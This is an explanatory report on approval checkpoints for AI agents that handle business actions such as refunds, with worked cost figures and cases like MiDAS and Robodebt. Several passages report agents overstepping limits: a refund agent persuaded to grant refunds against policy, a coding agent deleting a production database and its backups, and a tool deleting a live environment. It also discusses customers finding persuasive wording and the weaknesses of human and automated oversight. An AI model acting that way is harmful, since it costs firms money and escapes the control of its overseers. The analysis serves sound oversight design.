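# Redesigning Business Approval Checkpoints for AI Agents That Act in Seconds

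## What approval checkpoints do and why their slowness mattered

An approval checkpoint is a point in a business process where an action waits until a person or system with authority allows it. Companies put checkpoints in front of refunds, supplier payments, payroll changes and other actions that move money or commit the firm to something. They usually assume that one person will prepare the action and another will review and approve it. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps, such as issuing a refund, and carries them out through connected systems. It can prepare an action in seconds, while the person who approves it still needs minutes. A firm that wants to use agents for this work has to know what effects its approvals had, including a few that nobody planned.

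### One refund, handled by people

A customer writes to an online shop asking for $60 back on a pair of shoes that arrived damaged. A clerk looks up the order and sees that the customer paid, the courier delivered the shoes nine days ago, and nobody has refunded the order. The clerk then checks the shop's policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days if the customer sends a photograph, and enters a proposal to return $60 to the original card. The proposal sits in a queue for some hours until a supervisor opens it, reads the same order and policy, and approves it. The payment system then sends the money. At the end of the month, someone in accounts compares the refunds in the shop's records with the money that left the bank, a step called reconciliation.

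The queue is the approval checkpoint. It follows a rule called maker-checker, which says that the person who prepares a transaction may not approve it. Maker-checker is one application of a broader principle, segregation of duties. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this principle as splitting four kinds of work among different people: authorizing transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the assets. In the shoe refund, the clerk records, the supervisor authorizes, the accounts staff review, and none of them can take money out of the payment system directly. A clerk who did all four jobs could pay herself and record the payment as a return.

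The supervisor can approve the refund because she has spending authority, the amount a person may commit on the firm's behalf without asking anyone more senior. If the clerk's limit is zero and the supervisor's is $500, a $900 refund would also need the finance manager's approval. GAO calls this multilevel authorization and reserves it for riskier transactions.

The supervisor's check is a preventive control because it happens before the money leaves, while reconciliation is a detective control because it finds a wrong refund afterward. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally cheaper, and notes that a detective control's value depends on how quickly errors are then corrected. When managers would prefer a preventive control but cannot put one in place, GAO advises them to strengthen the detective controls and run them sooner. A shop that chooses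 to remove the supervisor from the refund process is in much the same position, and monthly reconciliation will then seem rather slow.

### What the second person is for

The most obvious purpose of an approval checkpoint is to catch mistakes. The clerk types $600 instead of $60, and the supervisor, seeing the order for the first time, notices. This works often enough that firms rely on it, but a second reader can miss even huge errors. In April 2024 Citigroup meant to credit a customer's account with $280 and credited it with $81 trillion. Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a payments employee missed the error and so did the official assigned to check the transaction. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citi, according to Reuters' *Citigroup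 mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). One case can't show how often checkers miss errors, but here a preventive control failed and a detective control caught the error after the payment posted.

A second person also deters fraud, since a thief then needs either an accomplice or a careless checker. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest "Report to the Nations" by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which people used their jobs to steal from their employers. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness behind the fraud in 33% of cases, the overriding of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. The override cases matter to anyone designing a checkpoint, because someone with enough power or nerve bypassed a control the organization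 had already built.

Organizations with management review lost a median of $84,000 per fraud, compared with $186,000 for those without it, and the frauds lasted 10 months instead of 18. ACFE counts any managerial review of controls, accounts or transactions, which is much broader than approving refunds one at a time, so these figures don't measure the value of a supervisor's individual approvals. The difference probably also reflects how well run the organizations are in general. Those with a written code of conduct had median losses 50% lower than those without one, though the document itself is unlikely to have prevented many thefts.

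The data is also limited to frauds that people committed, so it leaves out those that a checkpoint deterred. And each examiner described the largest case they had investigated in the period, which pushes the losses up.

The figures on collusion are more relevant to maker-checker. Frauds by one person had a median loss of $55,000, frauds by two people $125,000, and frauds by three or more $324,000. ACFE suggests that losses rise partly because several people working together can get past controls that would stop one. Bigger schemes may also need more people. About half of the cases involved more than one perpetrator, so a rule requiring two people is far from a guarantee against fraud. GAO also concedes that segregation of duties cannot fully prevent managers from overriding controls, because employees can collude.

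ACFE groups false refunds and false voided sales under "register disbursements", which turned up in 3% of all fraud cases and 11% of retail ones. The median scheme lasted 12 months and took $14,000, or about $1,200 a month, the slowest rate of any scheme in the study. The figure is rough because the breakdown of losses for this scheme covers only 26 cases. More than half of these schemes involved several people. The slow rate makes sense because someone has to enter each false refund by hand, between real customers, and keep the day's total from looking odd.

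This kind of deterrence depends on both people having something to lose. A clerk and a supervisor can each lose a job or face prosecution, and each knows that the other might report them. AI agents don't face these penalties, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that having one AI agent review another's action is less secure than using two separate humans.

The approval also confirms authority. When the supervisor approves the shoe refund from her own account, the payment system has evidence that somebody entitled to spend $60 of the shop's money decided to spend it. People seem to want to keep this confirmation when agents do the work, at least for large decisions. In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), a study of agents in the workplace, 95% of participants thought that a human must always confirm before an agent takes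 a critical business decision. Their examples included spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier and decisions that affect employees. The study also reports that participants did not think control required managing every step. A $60 refund would fall below almost any spending limit, so the result strongly supports human approval for the $5,000 cases but gives little reason to require it for the $60 ones.

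The supervisor also brings context, which is the hardest part to write down as a rule. She may know that a courier's van flooded on Tuesday and that forty parcels really were damaged. She may remember the customer from a dispute in the spring. None of this is on the clerk's screen, and if the shop had thought to put it there, it would already be part of the policy.

Last, the approval leaves a record of who decided. GAO requires managers to document transactions and the checks on them clearly enough for someone to examine later. If the refund turns out to be wrong, the shop can ask the supervisor what she saw. But a name in a log can also be just for show. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, sets out the many roles that people play inside automated decision processes. A summary of the article lists accountability among them, along with its cynical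 version, in which the person is there to absorb blame as a "liability sponge". The record is worth having when the person it names had the time and power to decide otherwise.

A single click does all of this, so its role is easy to underestimate. A shop that replaces the click with software that compares refunds with the order history still checks for errors, but may not notice that it has lost the deterrent and the context.

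### What the delay did

The functions described so far don't depend on delay. A supervisor who could read an order in one second would catch the same errors and leave the same record. But people read more slowly, so refunds spent hours in the queue, and the wait itself had effects that nobody had planned.

The delay capped the number of actions per hour, which limited the damage even when the reviewer missed errors. For example, a supervisor who takes 4 minutes to review each refund can approve at most 15 an hour. If the average refund is $60, the shop can pay out no more than $900 an hour through her, even if every proposed refund is wrong and she catches none of the errors. That limit comes from her reading speed rather than from a policy.

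This limit was soft, though, because a supervisor who stops reading and spends ten seconds on each refund can approve 360 an hour, worth $21,600. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny after many routine approvals, therefore both weakens the check and raises the amount that can be paid out each hour.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies system safety methods to AI, lists an overly slow controller as one way people can lose control of an AI system. If the system acts much faster than the person overseeing it, feedback arrives too quickly for that person to react. They then have to predict what the system will do, and predictions about a complex, fast system may be poor. This is reasoning about how control works, without experimental support, but it fits the refund queue well. A clerk and a supervisor work at roughly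 the same pace, so shops never had to think about their relative speed.

The queue also allowed time for new information to arrive. While the shoe refund waited, the customer could write to say that the damage had wiped off. The warehouse could open the returned box and find it empty. The card company could report that the customer had already disputed the charge, which meant the shop was about to pay twice. A system that pays four seconds after the request can use only what is already in the order record.

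Delay can work against the shop here as well. Waiting before the supervisor decides adds information to her decision, but waiting between her decision and the payment lets the facts she relied on go out of date. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution gap. Their software ties each approval to the facts that justified it, cancels the permission if a relevant fact changes, and checks again at the moment of execution. In 42 scripted cases, it identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated, held 14 of the affected actions, and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system did not recheck approvals, by design, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often approvals go out of date in a working business. Some of the authors also work at a vendor. Still, the gap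 matters for the shoe refund, because the supervisor could approve it on Friday and the empty box could turn up on Saturday, before the payment system sends the money on Monday.

The third effect was a chance to notice patterns. A supervisor who has spent a morning on refunds may see that nine of them went to the same card, or that one clerk's proposals keep coming in just under a limit. A checker who looks at one refund at a time, however carefully, will not find these patterns. The employee who caught the Citigroup error found it in the balances, not in the transaction. ACFE found that tips uncovered 43% of frauds, whereas management review uncovered 13%. Employees supplied more than half of the tips. A good deal of detection therefore comes from people who happen to be near the process, and a refund desk with no clerks has fewer of them.

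A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check. The Citigroup transaction was due for processing at the start of the next business day, so there was time to catch it, but nobody did until after it had posted.

Other fields slow people down on purpose. Chen and Schmidt (2024) argue against the common presumption in behavioural design that friction is always bad. They note that a well-placed obstacle can interrupt people acting on autopilot, and that a waiting period can give them time to reconsider a hasty decision. The summary of *Humans in the Loop* lists friction as a separate human role, in which a person's presence slows down an automated system where speed is the source of harm. Neither source measured a refund desk, but they suggest that a firm could choose its delays deliberately. Most firms have inherited theirs. Those inherited delays limited loss before detection, the money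 a fault costs before someone finds and stops it.

### What the waiting cost

Most refunds are correct, but the queue delayed them as long as the wrong ones. The customer with the damaged shoes was owed $60 on the first day and got it on the second or third. Sometimes the supervisor refused a refund that the policy allowed (a false block), and the customer either started again or gave up.

Queues also grow quickly when requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. If a supervisor who can handle 15 refund requests an hour receives 20, the backlog grows by five an hour. After an eight-hour shift, the backlog is 40 refunds, and the next customer waits two hours and forty minutes before anyone opens the case. The shop can hire a second supervisor, or the first can spend less time on each request.

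Small firms often have too few people to separate duties. A business of five will struggle to find four who can each handle a different part of a transaction. In the fraud study, 41% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees had management review, compared with 79% of larger ones. GAO asks managers to design alternative controls where separating duties is impractical.

Agents make the bottleneck worse because they produce more to review. *AI Security Priorities* describes this in software development, where agents write and change code faster than colleagues can review it, and adds that people could end up spending much of their time managing agents' permissions. Some actions are too urgent to wait for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to build and defend software, gives the example of a machine that is leaking data to an attacker. Somebody has to disconnect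 it from the network at once. Requiring a person's approval for each such step would give only the appearance of control, and the organization would soon drop the rule. A customer can wait an hour for a refund without harm, however, so a shop has much more choice about where to put the delay.

### The retailer in the worked example

The rest of the argument uses figures for an invented online retailer. The retailer handles refunds the way the shoe shop does, but on a larger scale, and is considering an AI agent for the work.

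| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Refunds | 5,000 a day, spread evenly over 24 hours |
| Average refund | $60 |
| Time for one human review | 4 minutes, or 15 reviews an hour |
| Cost of one human review | $3 |
| Time for the agent to decide | seconds |
| Share of the agent's refunds that are wrong | 2% |

These figures are all assumptions, not data from a real company or survey, and their main advantage is that they are easy to multiply. A wrong refund is one the retailer should not have paid, and wrong refunds average $60, like the rest. The cost of a review assumes that a reviewer costs the firm $45 an hour, including overheads. The even spread of requests is the least realistic assumption, since real refund requests rise after holidays and sales and fall in the early morning. Readers with figures from an actual business can substitute them.

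On these numbers, about 208 refund requests worth $12,500 arrive every hour. The agent can decide them almost as they arrive, and it will get about four wrong each hour, or 100 a day. One human reviewer working at the assumed pace can check 15 an hour, roughly 7% of the total, and each review costs a twentieth of the average refund. A manager who sees this mismatch will be tempted to remove the reviewer.

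## What goes wrong when a checkpoint is removed

The retailer's manager has a decent argument for removing the reviewer. Reviewing all 5,000 daily refunds at $3 each would cost $15,000 a day, while the agent's 100 wrong refunds cost $6,000. Even if the reviewer caught every error, the reviews would cost two and a half times what they saved, and 4,900 customers a day would wait for money the retailer owed them.

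The retailer's reviewer would miss some wrong refunds, just as Citigroup's checker missed the $81 trillion credit. If she stops half of them (a catch rate of 50%), she saves the retailer $3,000 a day.

Managers have also seen how much time AI saves elsewhere in customer service. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser who once clicked through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now types a prompt. L'Oréal saved that time on manual steps rather than approvals, but a firm that has cut a ten-minute job to seconds will scrutinize an hours-long approval queue more closely.

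The manager's arithmetic assumes that errors will continue to affect 2% of refunds, cost $60 each and be unrelated to one another. A reviewer who costs more than she saves on an ordinary day could still be worth having if she prevents very large losses on a single night. That depends on how an agent's errors arise and how long they continue.

### One misreading in every case

The retailer's policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days. Suppose it doesn't say when the 30 days begin. One clerk counts from the order date, another from the delivery, and a third asks the supervisor. An agent might count from the day the customer reported the damage, in which case every damaged item qualifies, however old the purchase. The agent will probably read the rule the same way for every customer. Clerks would have read it differently, and their disagreement would eventually have reached someone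 who could settle it.

A misreading can also come from an old document. Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that, according to Amazon, only one incident involved AI tools, and it occurred after an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents. The Financial Times and CNBC, which saw internal documents, describe a larger role for AI-assisted changes. Even in Amazon's version, an engineer stood between the agent and the website and still acted on the wrong information. A refund agent working from last year's returns policy would issue refunds without anyone in between.

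DigitalToday, retelling a CNBC report, describes a drinks company whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production. The company was left with hundreds of thousands of excess units as a result.

The best figures on repeated errors come from two government systems, one in Michigan and one in Australia. Both were conventional software that made decisions about people's benefits, and both cut human checking years before anyone used AI agents for such work.

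In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS decided many cases on its own and referred others to an investigator. The state stopped the fully automated decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results.

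| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An explainer from the University of Michigan (2024) gives the widely quoted error rate of 93%. That figure matches an early state review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public covered in *State review* (2016). The 85% figure comes from the completed review.

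The investigators may not account for the whole difference between 85% and 44%, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the investigators may have received those with stronger evidence. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant was owed the money. In most reversals, the claimant had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Even so, 44% is a very poor result for a process with a human in it, which gives some support to the manager's case for removing the checkpoint.

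One reason for that 44% appears in an interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The state was then about halfway through reviewing the cases that had some staff involvement. It had reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of the reversals came from one practice, averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. If someone worked for the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits, the average made it look as though they had been earning throughout. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

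Roughly 4,900 wrong findings had one cause, and staff involvement had not prevented them. A second person protects against a repeated misreading only if they are free to read the case differently, because an investigator who applies the same averaging rule as the computer will tend to reach the same answer.

Australia made a very similar mistake with a welfare scheme called Robodebt. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. If the estimate differed from the income the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would truthfully report no income for 13 fortnights. The system would average their income to $1,000 a fortnight and treat that amount as undeclared income in each of those 13.

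Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, while Information Age counts 526,000 people who received notices. The government eventually reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry into the scheme. When he released the findings, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

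The commission also criticised the software's rigidity. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of business rules that allowed no departure from a defined set of actions. An AI agent is more flexible and could understand from a seasonal worker's letter why the average was misleading, but it could also act on a false explanation.

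### Customers who find the right words

Customers have always talked clerks into refunds, but at a desk with 14 clerks, a story that persuades one may not persuade another. The retailer's agent uses the same model and instructions for every customer, so wording that works for one customer has a fair chance of working for others. The first customer can also post it where thousands of people will see it. The model's answers vary, so the wording may fail half the time, but trying again takes only a few seconds.

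There is little public evidence for this. CX Foundation (2026), a trade site for customer service, reports that Chipotle's customer service agent answered coding questions in March 2026. The incident suggests that a conversation can lead such an agent to do things outside its job. It doesn't show that customers can get money this way, or that they share the method.

A closer example is a refund agent that Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, described to CNBC. In DigitalToday's retelling, the agent ignored the company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Viswesan attributed the problem to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions rather than to a technical defect. The account does not name the company or give the number or cost of the refunds. It is also indirect, since Viswesan was describing another company's agent and DigitalToday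 was retelling that description.

*How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident, though it mentions neither IBM nor CNBC, and adds a cause. A customer persuaded the agent to issue a refund and then left a glowing public review. The agent connected the refund with the praise and began granting refunds more freely, pursuing customer satisfaction instead of following the company's policy.

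Amla is an executive at Kyndryl, an IT services firm with a commercial interest in helping companies control their agents. He doesn't explain how the agent learned of the review, and many agents retain nothing from one customer to the next unless their builders give them a memory or train them further on past results. He also writes that the refunds violated company policy and, a paragraph later, that the agent did not violate a rule. Both could be true if the policy was written down but nobody had turned it into a limit on what the agent could do.

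The same drift can happen even if the agent doesn't learn. Suppose the retailer's staff try new instructions for the agent each week and keep whichever version earns the better satisfaction score. Customers who receive $60 they weren't owed tend to give high scores, so the staff will keep choosing the more generous version without anyone having decided to relax the policy. A supervisor who had to account for the refund budget would have had reason to object.

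### Errors that look like success

ITWeb describes a hypothetical refund in which an agent reads the complaint, interprets the returns policy, pays the customer and closes the case within seconds. The finance department later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never returned the item.

At the invented retailer, that refund would leave no sign of a problem. The customer service system would show a closed case, the payment system would show a successful payment, and the customer would give five stars. Month-end reconciliation would not flag it either, because the retailer's records and the bank's would both show $60.

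Reconciliation can find a payment that went missing or changed on the way, but not a bad decision that the payment system carried out correctly. To find that, someone has to compare the case with the policy, which was the supervisor's job. A retailer that removes the supervisor and relies on its existing monthly check may have no control left that could find this kind of error.

DigitalToday reports that Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft, told CNBC that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. She said small errors can build up before a company recognises the problem.

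Wrong refusals are even harder to see, because no money moves. The agent tells a customer that her damaged shoes don't qualify, she gives up, and the retailer keeps $60 that it owed her. The assumed 2% counts only wrong payments, so these cases would add to it. They also make the refund budget look better. When clerks did the work, she could write again and perhaps reach someone who read the policy more sensibly, but now her second message goes to the same agent.

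A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a retailer's refusals are correct. Michigan's figures suggest that many wrongly refused customers would not complain. About 5,000 of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period went through appeals. The later review covered 62,784 that had not, and the percentages reversed imply that the state withdrew around 44,000 of those. People accused of fraud had much more reason to object than a customer who is short $60, but they may also have found an appeal more daunting than emailing a shop, so the comparison is loose.

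### Loss before detection

The cost of a fault depends on how fast it produces wrong actions, how much each one costs and how long it runs. Multiplying the three gives the loss before detection:

**loss before detection = wrong actions per hour × average loss per action × hours until someone finds and stops the fault**

Suppose that at 10 p.m. a customer finds wording that persuades the retailer's agent to refund any order, and posts it online. The agent then pays 600 wrong refunds an hour, on top of its usual work, until staff arrive at 6 a.m. and switch it off. At $60 per refund, the retailer loses $288,000 over the eight hours.

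The retailer normally receives only 208 refund requests an hour, so the figure of 600 wrong refunds an hour assumes that the loophole attracts people who would not otherwise have asked. The agent answers them all, and by morning it has paid 4,800 wrong refunds, almost as many as the number of requests the retailer receives on a normal day.

A clerk who fell for the same wording could approve 15 refunds an hour. If every refund in an eight-hour shift were wrong, the loss would be 15 × $60 × 8, or $7,200, which is one-fortieth of the agent's loss.

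That comparison understates the possible loss with human clerks, because the retailer needs 14 on duty, each handling 15 refunds an hour, to keep up with its normal volume. If the wording fooled all 14 on every case, they would pay 210 refunds an hour and lose $100,800 overnight, while the remaining requests waited in the queue until morning. If it fooled only two, and the other 12 rejected the requests that reached them, the loss would be $14,400.

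The second of these is more realistic for a persuasive message, since people differ in what they will believe, and one of the 12 might well mention the strange requests to a colleague. But if head office sends all 14 clerks a memo with the wrong refund window, they will all make the same mistake, much as Michigan's staff and software used the same averaging rule. A team's advantage comes from its members' different judgments, so it shrinks when they all work from the same faulty rule.

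The steady 2% of errors needs its own calculation. At $6,000 a day, the loss reaches $180,000 if nobody investigates for 30 days.

| Fault | Wrong refunds per hour | Time until stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk, fooled every time | 15 | 8 hours | $7,200 |
| Two clerks out of 14, fooled every time | 30 | 8 hours | $14,400 |
| All 14 clerks, fooled every time | 210 | 8 hours | $100,800 |
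| Agent with the loophole | 600 | 8 hours | $288,000 |
| Agent with steady 2% errors | about 4 | 30 days | $180,000 |

These two agent faults need different kinds of detection. On an ordinary night, the retailer pays about 1,670 refunds worth a total of $100,000 in eight hours. The loophole nearly quadruples that total, so anyone who glanced at the figures would know something was wrong. The loss is large because nobody looked until morning. If someone had stopped the agent after half an hour, the loss would have been $18,000.

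The steady errors would not show up in the totals. The agent processes refunds faster, but the retailer still pays 5,000 a day, so a person could watch the hourly figures for a year without finding a single wrong refund. Finding the errors requires someone to check individual cases.

The missing reviewer accounts for only part of the $180,000, because she would have stopped only the wrong refunds she noticed. At a catch rate of 50%, her absence accounts for $90,000, while 30 days of her reviews would have cost $450,000. The manager's original argument therefore still holds for steady, unrelated errors on small refunds, but not for the loophole. In that case, reviewers who caught half of the wrong refunds would have saved $144,000 in one night, and their limited reading speed would have held back many more.

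The loss also continues after someone finds the fault, because the formula runs until someone stops it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an inquiry overview hosted by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. The government continued to raise debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, almost three years later. A retailer is unlikely to take that long, but the strange refunds could easily continue for a weekend if the employee who sees them has no authority to switch off the agent.

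Switching off the agent may also require a company to halt several workflows at once, AI operations experts warn, according to DigitalToday. If the refund agent has already sent 500 payments to the payment system, stopping the agent will not necessarily stop those payments.

### When one action is enough

Some losses happen all at once. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the startup PocketOS, wrote on social media that an AI coding agent had deleted his company's entire production database, the live data the business depended on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the backups were deleted too, and that Crane also blamed Railway, the company's cloud provider, for how its system handled the deletion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review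 Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, a single request to Railway deleted both the database and the backups.

The details, including the nine seconds, come from Crane's account, and he had an obvious grievance against both suppliers. If he is right about the timing, no detective control could have helped, because anyone who noticed the deletion once it had finished would have been too late. A pause before the request, or backups the agent couldn't reach, might have saved the data.

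A $60 refund matters much less, and the retailer can absorb thousands of them. But an agent that can issue refunds may also have permission to change a customer's bank details or delete an order record, perhaps because someone found it easier to grant all the permissions at once. Removing the approval for refunds could then remove it for those actions too.

A dispute over Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, centres on permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the events. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. In both incidents,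 AWS had given the tool the same permissions as the engineer using it and did not require the second person's approval that such changes would normally need.

Amazon rejects much of this. It attributes the December interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

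Amazon has a point, since an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But an approval can also disappear this way without anyone deciding to remove it. Someone sets an employee's access too broadly, the employee hands a task to an agent, and the agent can do everything the employee can. The same thing would happen at the refund desk if a supervisor let an agent work through her own account, with her $500 limit and her power to approve.

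After the December incident, AWS made peer review by a second engineer mandatory for access to live systems. The retailer could likewise respond to a bad night by having people review every refund again. At 208 refunds an hour, it would need 14 reviewers on duty around the clock, with four minutes for each refund.

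## What happens when a person must approve every action

Keeping 14 reviewers on duty at every hour requires far more than 14 employees. At four minutes each, 5,000 refunds take about 333 hours to review. A reviewer on a seven-hour shift can clear 105 refunds, so the retailer needs 48 reviewers every day, plus cover for holidays and sick leave.

A firm that bought an agent to save labour is more likely to have ten reviewers. Together they have 70 hours a day, which allows 50 seconds for each of the 5,000 refunds that arrive daily. If they take four minutes on each refund instead, they clear 1,050 a day and leave 3,950 waiting. After five days the queue holds 19,750 refunds, and the customer at the back will wait nearly 19 days for a decision.

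### The price of enough reviewers

Hiring exactly enough reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Fourteen people can handle 210 refunds an hour, and about 208 arrive, so the team has room for fewer than two extra refunds an hour. If courier problems one morning produce 20 additional requests, the team needs 12 hours to catch up. A fifteenth reviewer raises capacity to 225 an hour and cuts the catch-up time to 72 minutes.

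Reviewers can't use quiet spells to get ahead, because they can't review a refund before a customer requests it. Each busy spell leaves a backlog, and a team working close to full load has little spare capacity to clear it. Call centres plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average. With the retailer's figures, it gives an average wait of about 35 minutes for 14 reviewers, two and a half minutes for 15, and under a minute for 16. Real requests bunch together after sales and holidays, so real waits would be longer. A team of 15 is also idle for about 7% of its time, which makes the fifteenth post easy to cut.

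Reviewers can cost more than the agent they supervise. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable costs of a banking customer service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, "frequently" account for another 20 to 25%. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a MongoDB executive, cites the oversight figure as a finding, but McKinsey doesn't say how many agents it looked at or how it measured their costs. The percentages leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, so oversight is a smaller share of the total.

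For another banking task, signing up new customers, McKinsey expects experts in risk and other areas to review only 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. As a rough illustration, if reviewing 15% of runs made up 75% of the variable cost, reviewing all of them would make up about 95%.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

The retailer's ten reviewers can avoid a backlog by spending 50 seconds on each refund. Their wages total $3,150 a day, so they would pay for themselves if they stopped 53 of the 100 wrong refunds. Nobody seems to have measured how many wrong refunds people catch at that pace. The closest evidence comes from programmers, who have approved small actions one after another for the past couple of years.

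Under manual approval, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people answer these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

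People stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, which judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked six that it would have allowed.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates describe different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. About five in six testers in the early group approved the command before they'd had much chance to get tired, so fatigue during the session can't account for most of the misses.

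Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Someone who stood to lose her own files would probably read more carefully, and so might a supervisor who has to answer for the refund budget. But the command in the test was obviously dangerous, which made it easier to catch than a wrong $60 refund that looks much like a correct one.

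If the retailer's reviewers caught errors at the same rate as the testers, they would stop about 14 wrong refunds a day, which would save $816 but cost $3,150 in wages. The catch rate from a coding test may not apply to refunds, but the reviewers would have to catch nearly four times as many errors to cover their wages.

Anthropic's data from ordinary use are harder to interpret, because an approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are reviewing carefully. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many people click without reading. But a perfect reviewer at the retailer would approve 98% of refunds, because 98% are correct.

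The same users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. People can dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this figure doesn't measure how many problems they catch. It does suggest that people will still read and object when the question seems worth their time. A reviewer who is asked 500 times a shift to confirm $60 has little reason to think any of those requests is worth it.

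Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. An AI model did the grading, and the gap may partly reflect differences in the work people were doing, since users mostly choose their own setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

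According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and describes how frequent prompts lead users either to approve everything blindly or to let the agent run unchecked. If a retailer asks its staff for too many approvals, they may therefore turn the prompts off.

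Even a careful reviewer can miss a harmful action. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt shows the command but not its effects. A request to build a program looks harmless even if a malicious component will read the user's private login key during the build. Similarly, a refund screen may show a request for $60 and a photograph of damaged shoes, but not that the customer has sent the same photograph to three other shops.

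### Seven months of reviewing an agent's code

Anthropic's testers took part in a single session, whereas a refund reviewer comes back every day. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in reviewers' behavior over seven months. It used public records of pull requests written by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to software that someone reviews before it joins the main code. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

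The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups according to how many the reviewer had already done. The least experienced group approved 27.9% of the changes, and the most experienced approved 42.4%. Inline comments, which are notes on particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The researchers also compared each person's earlier and later reviews and found a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

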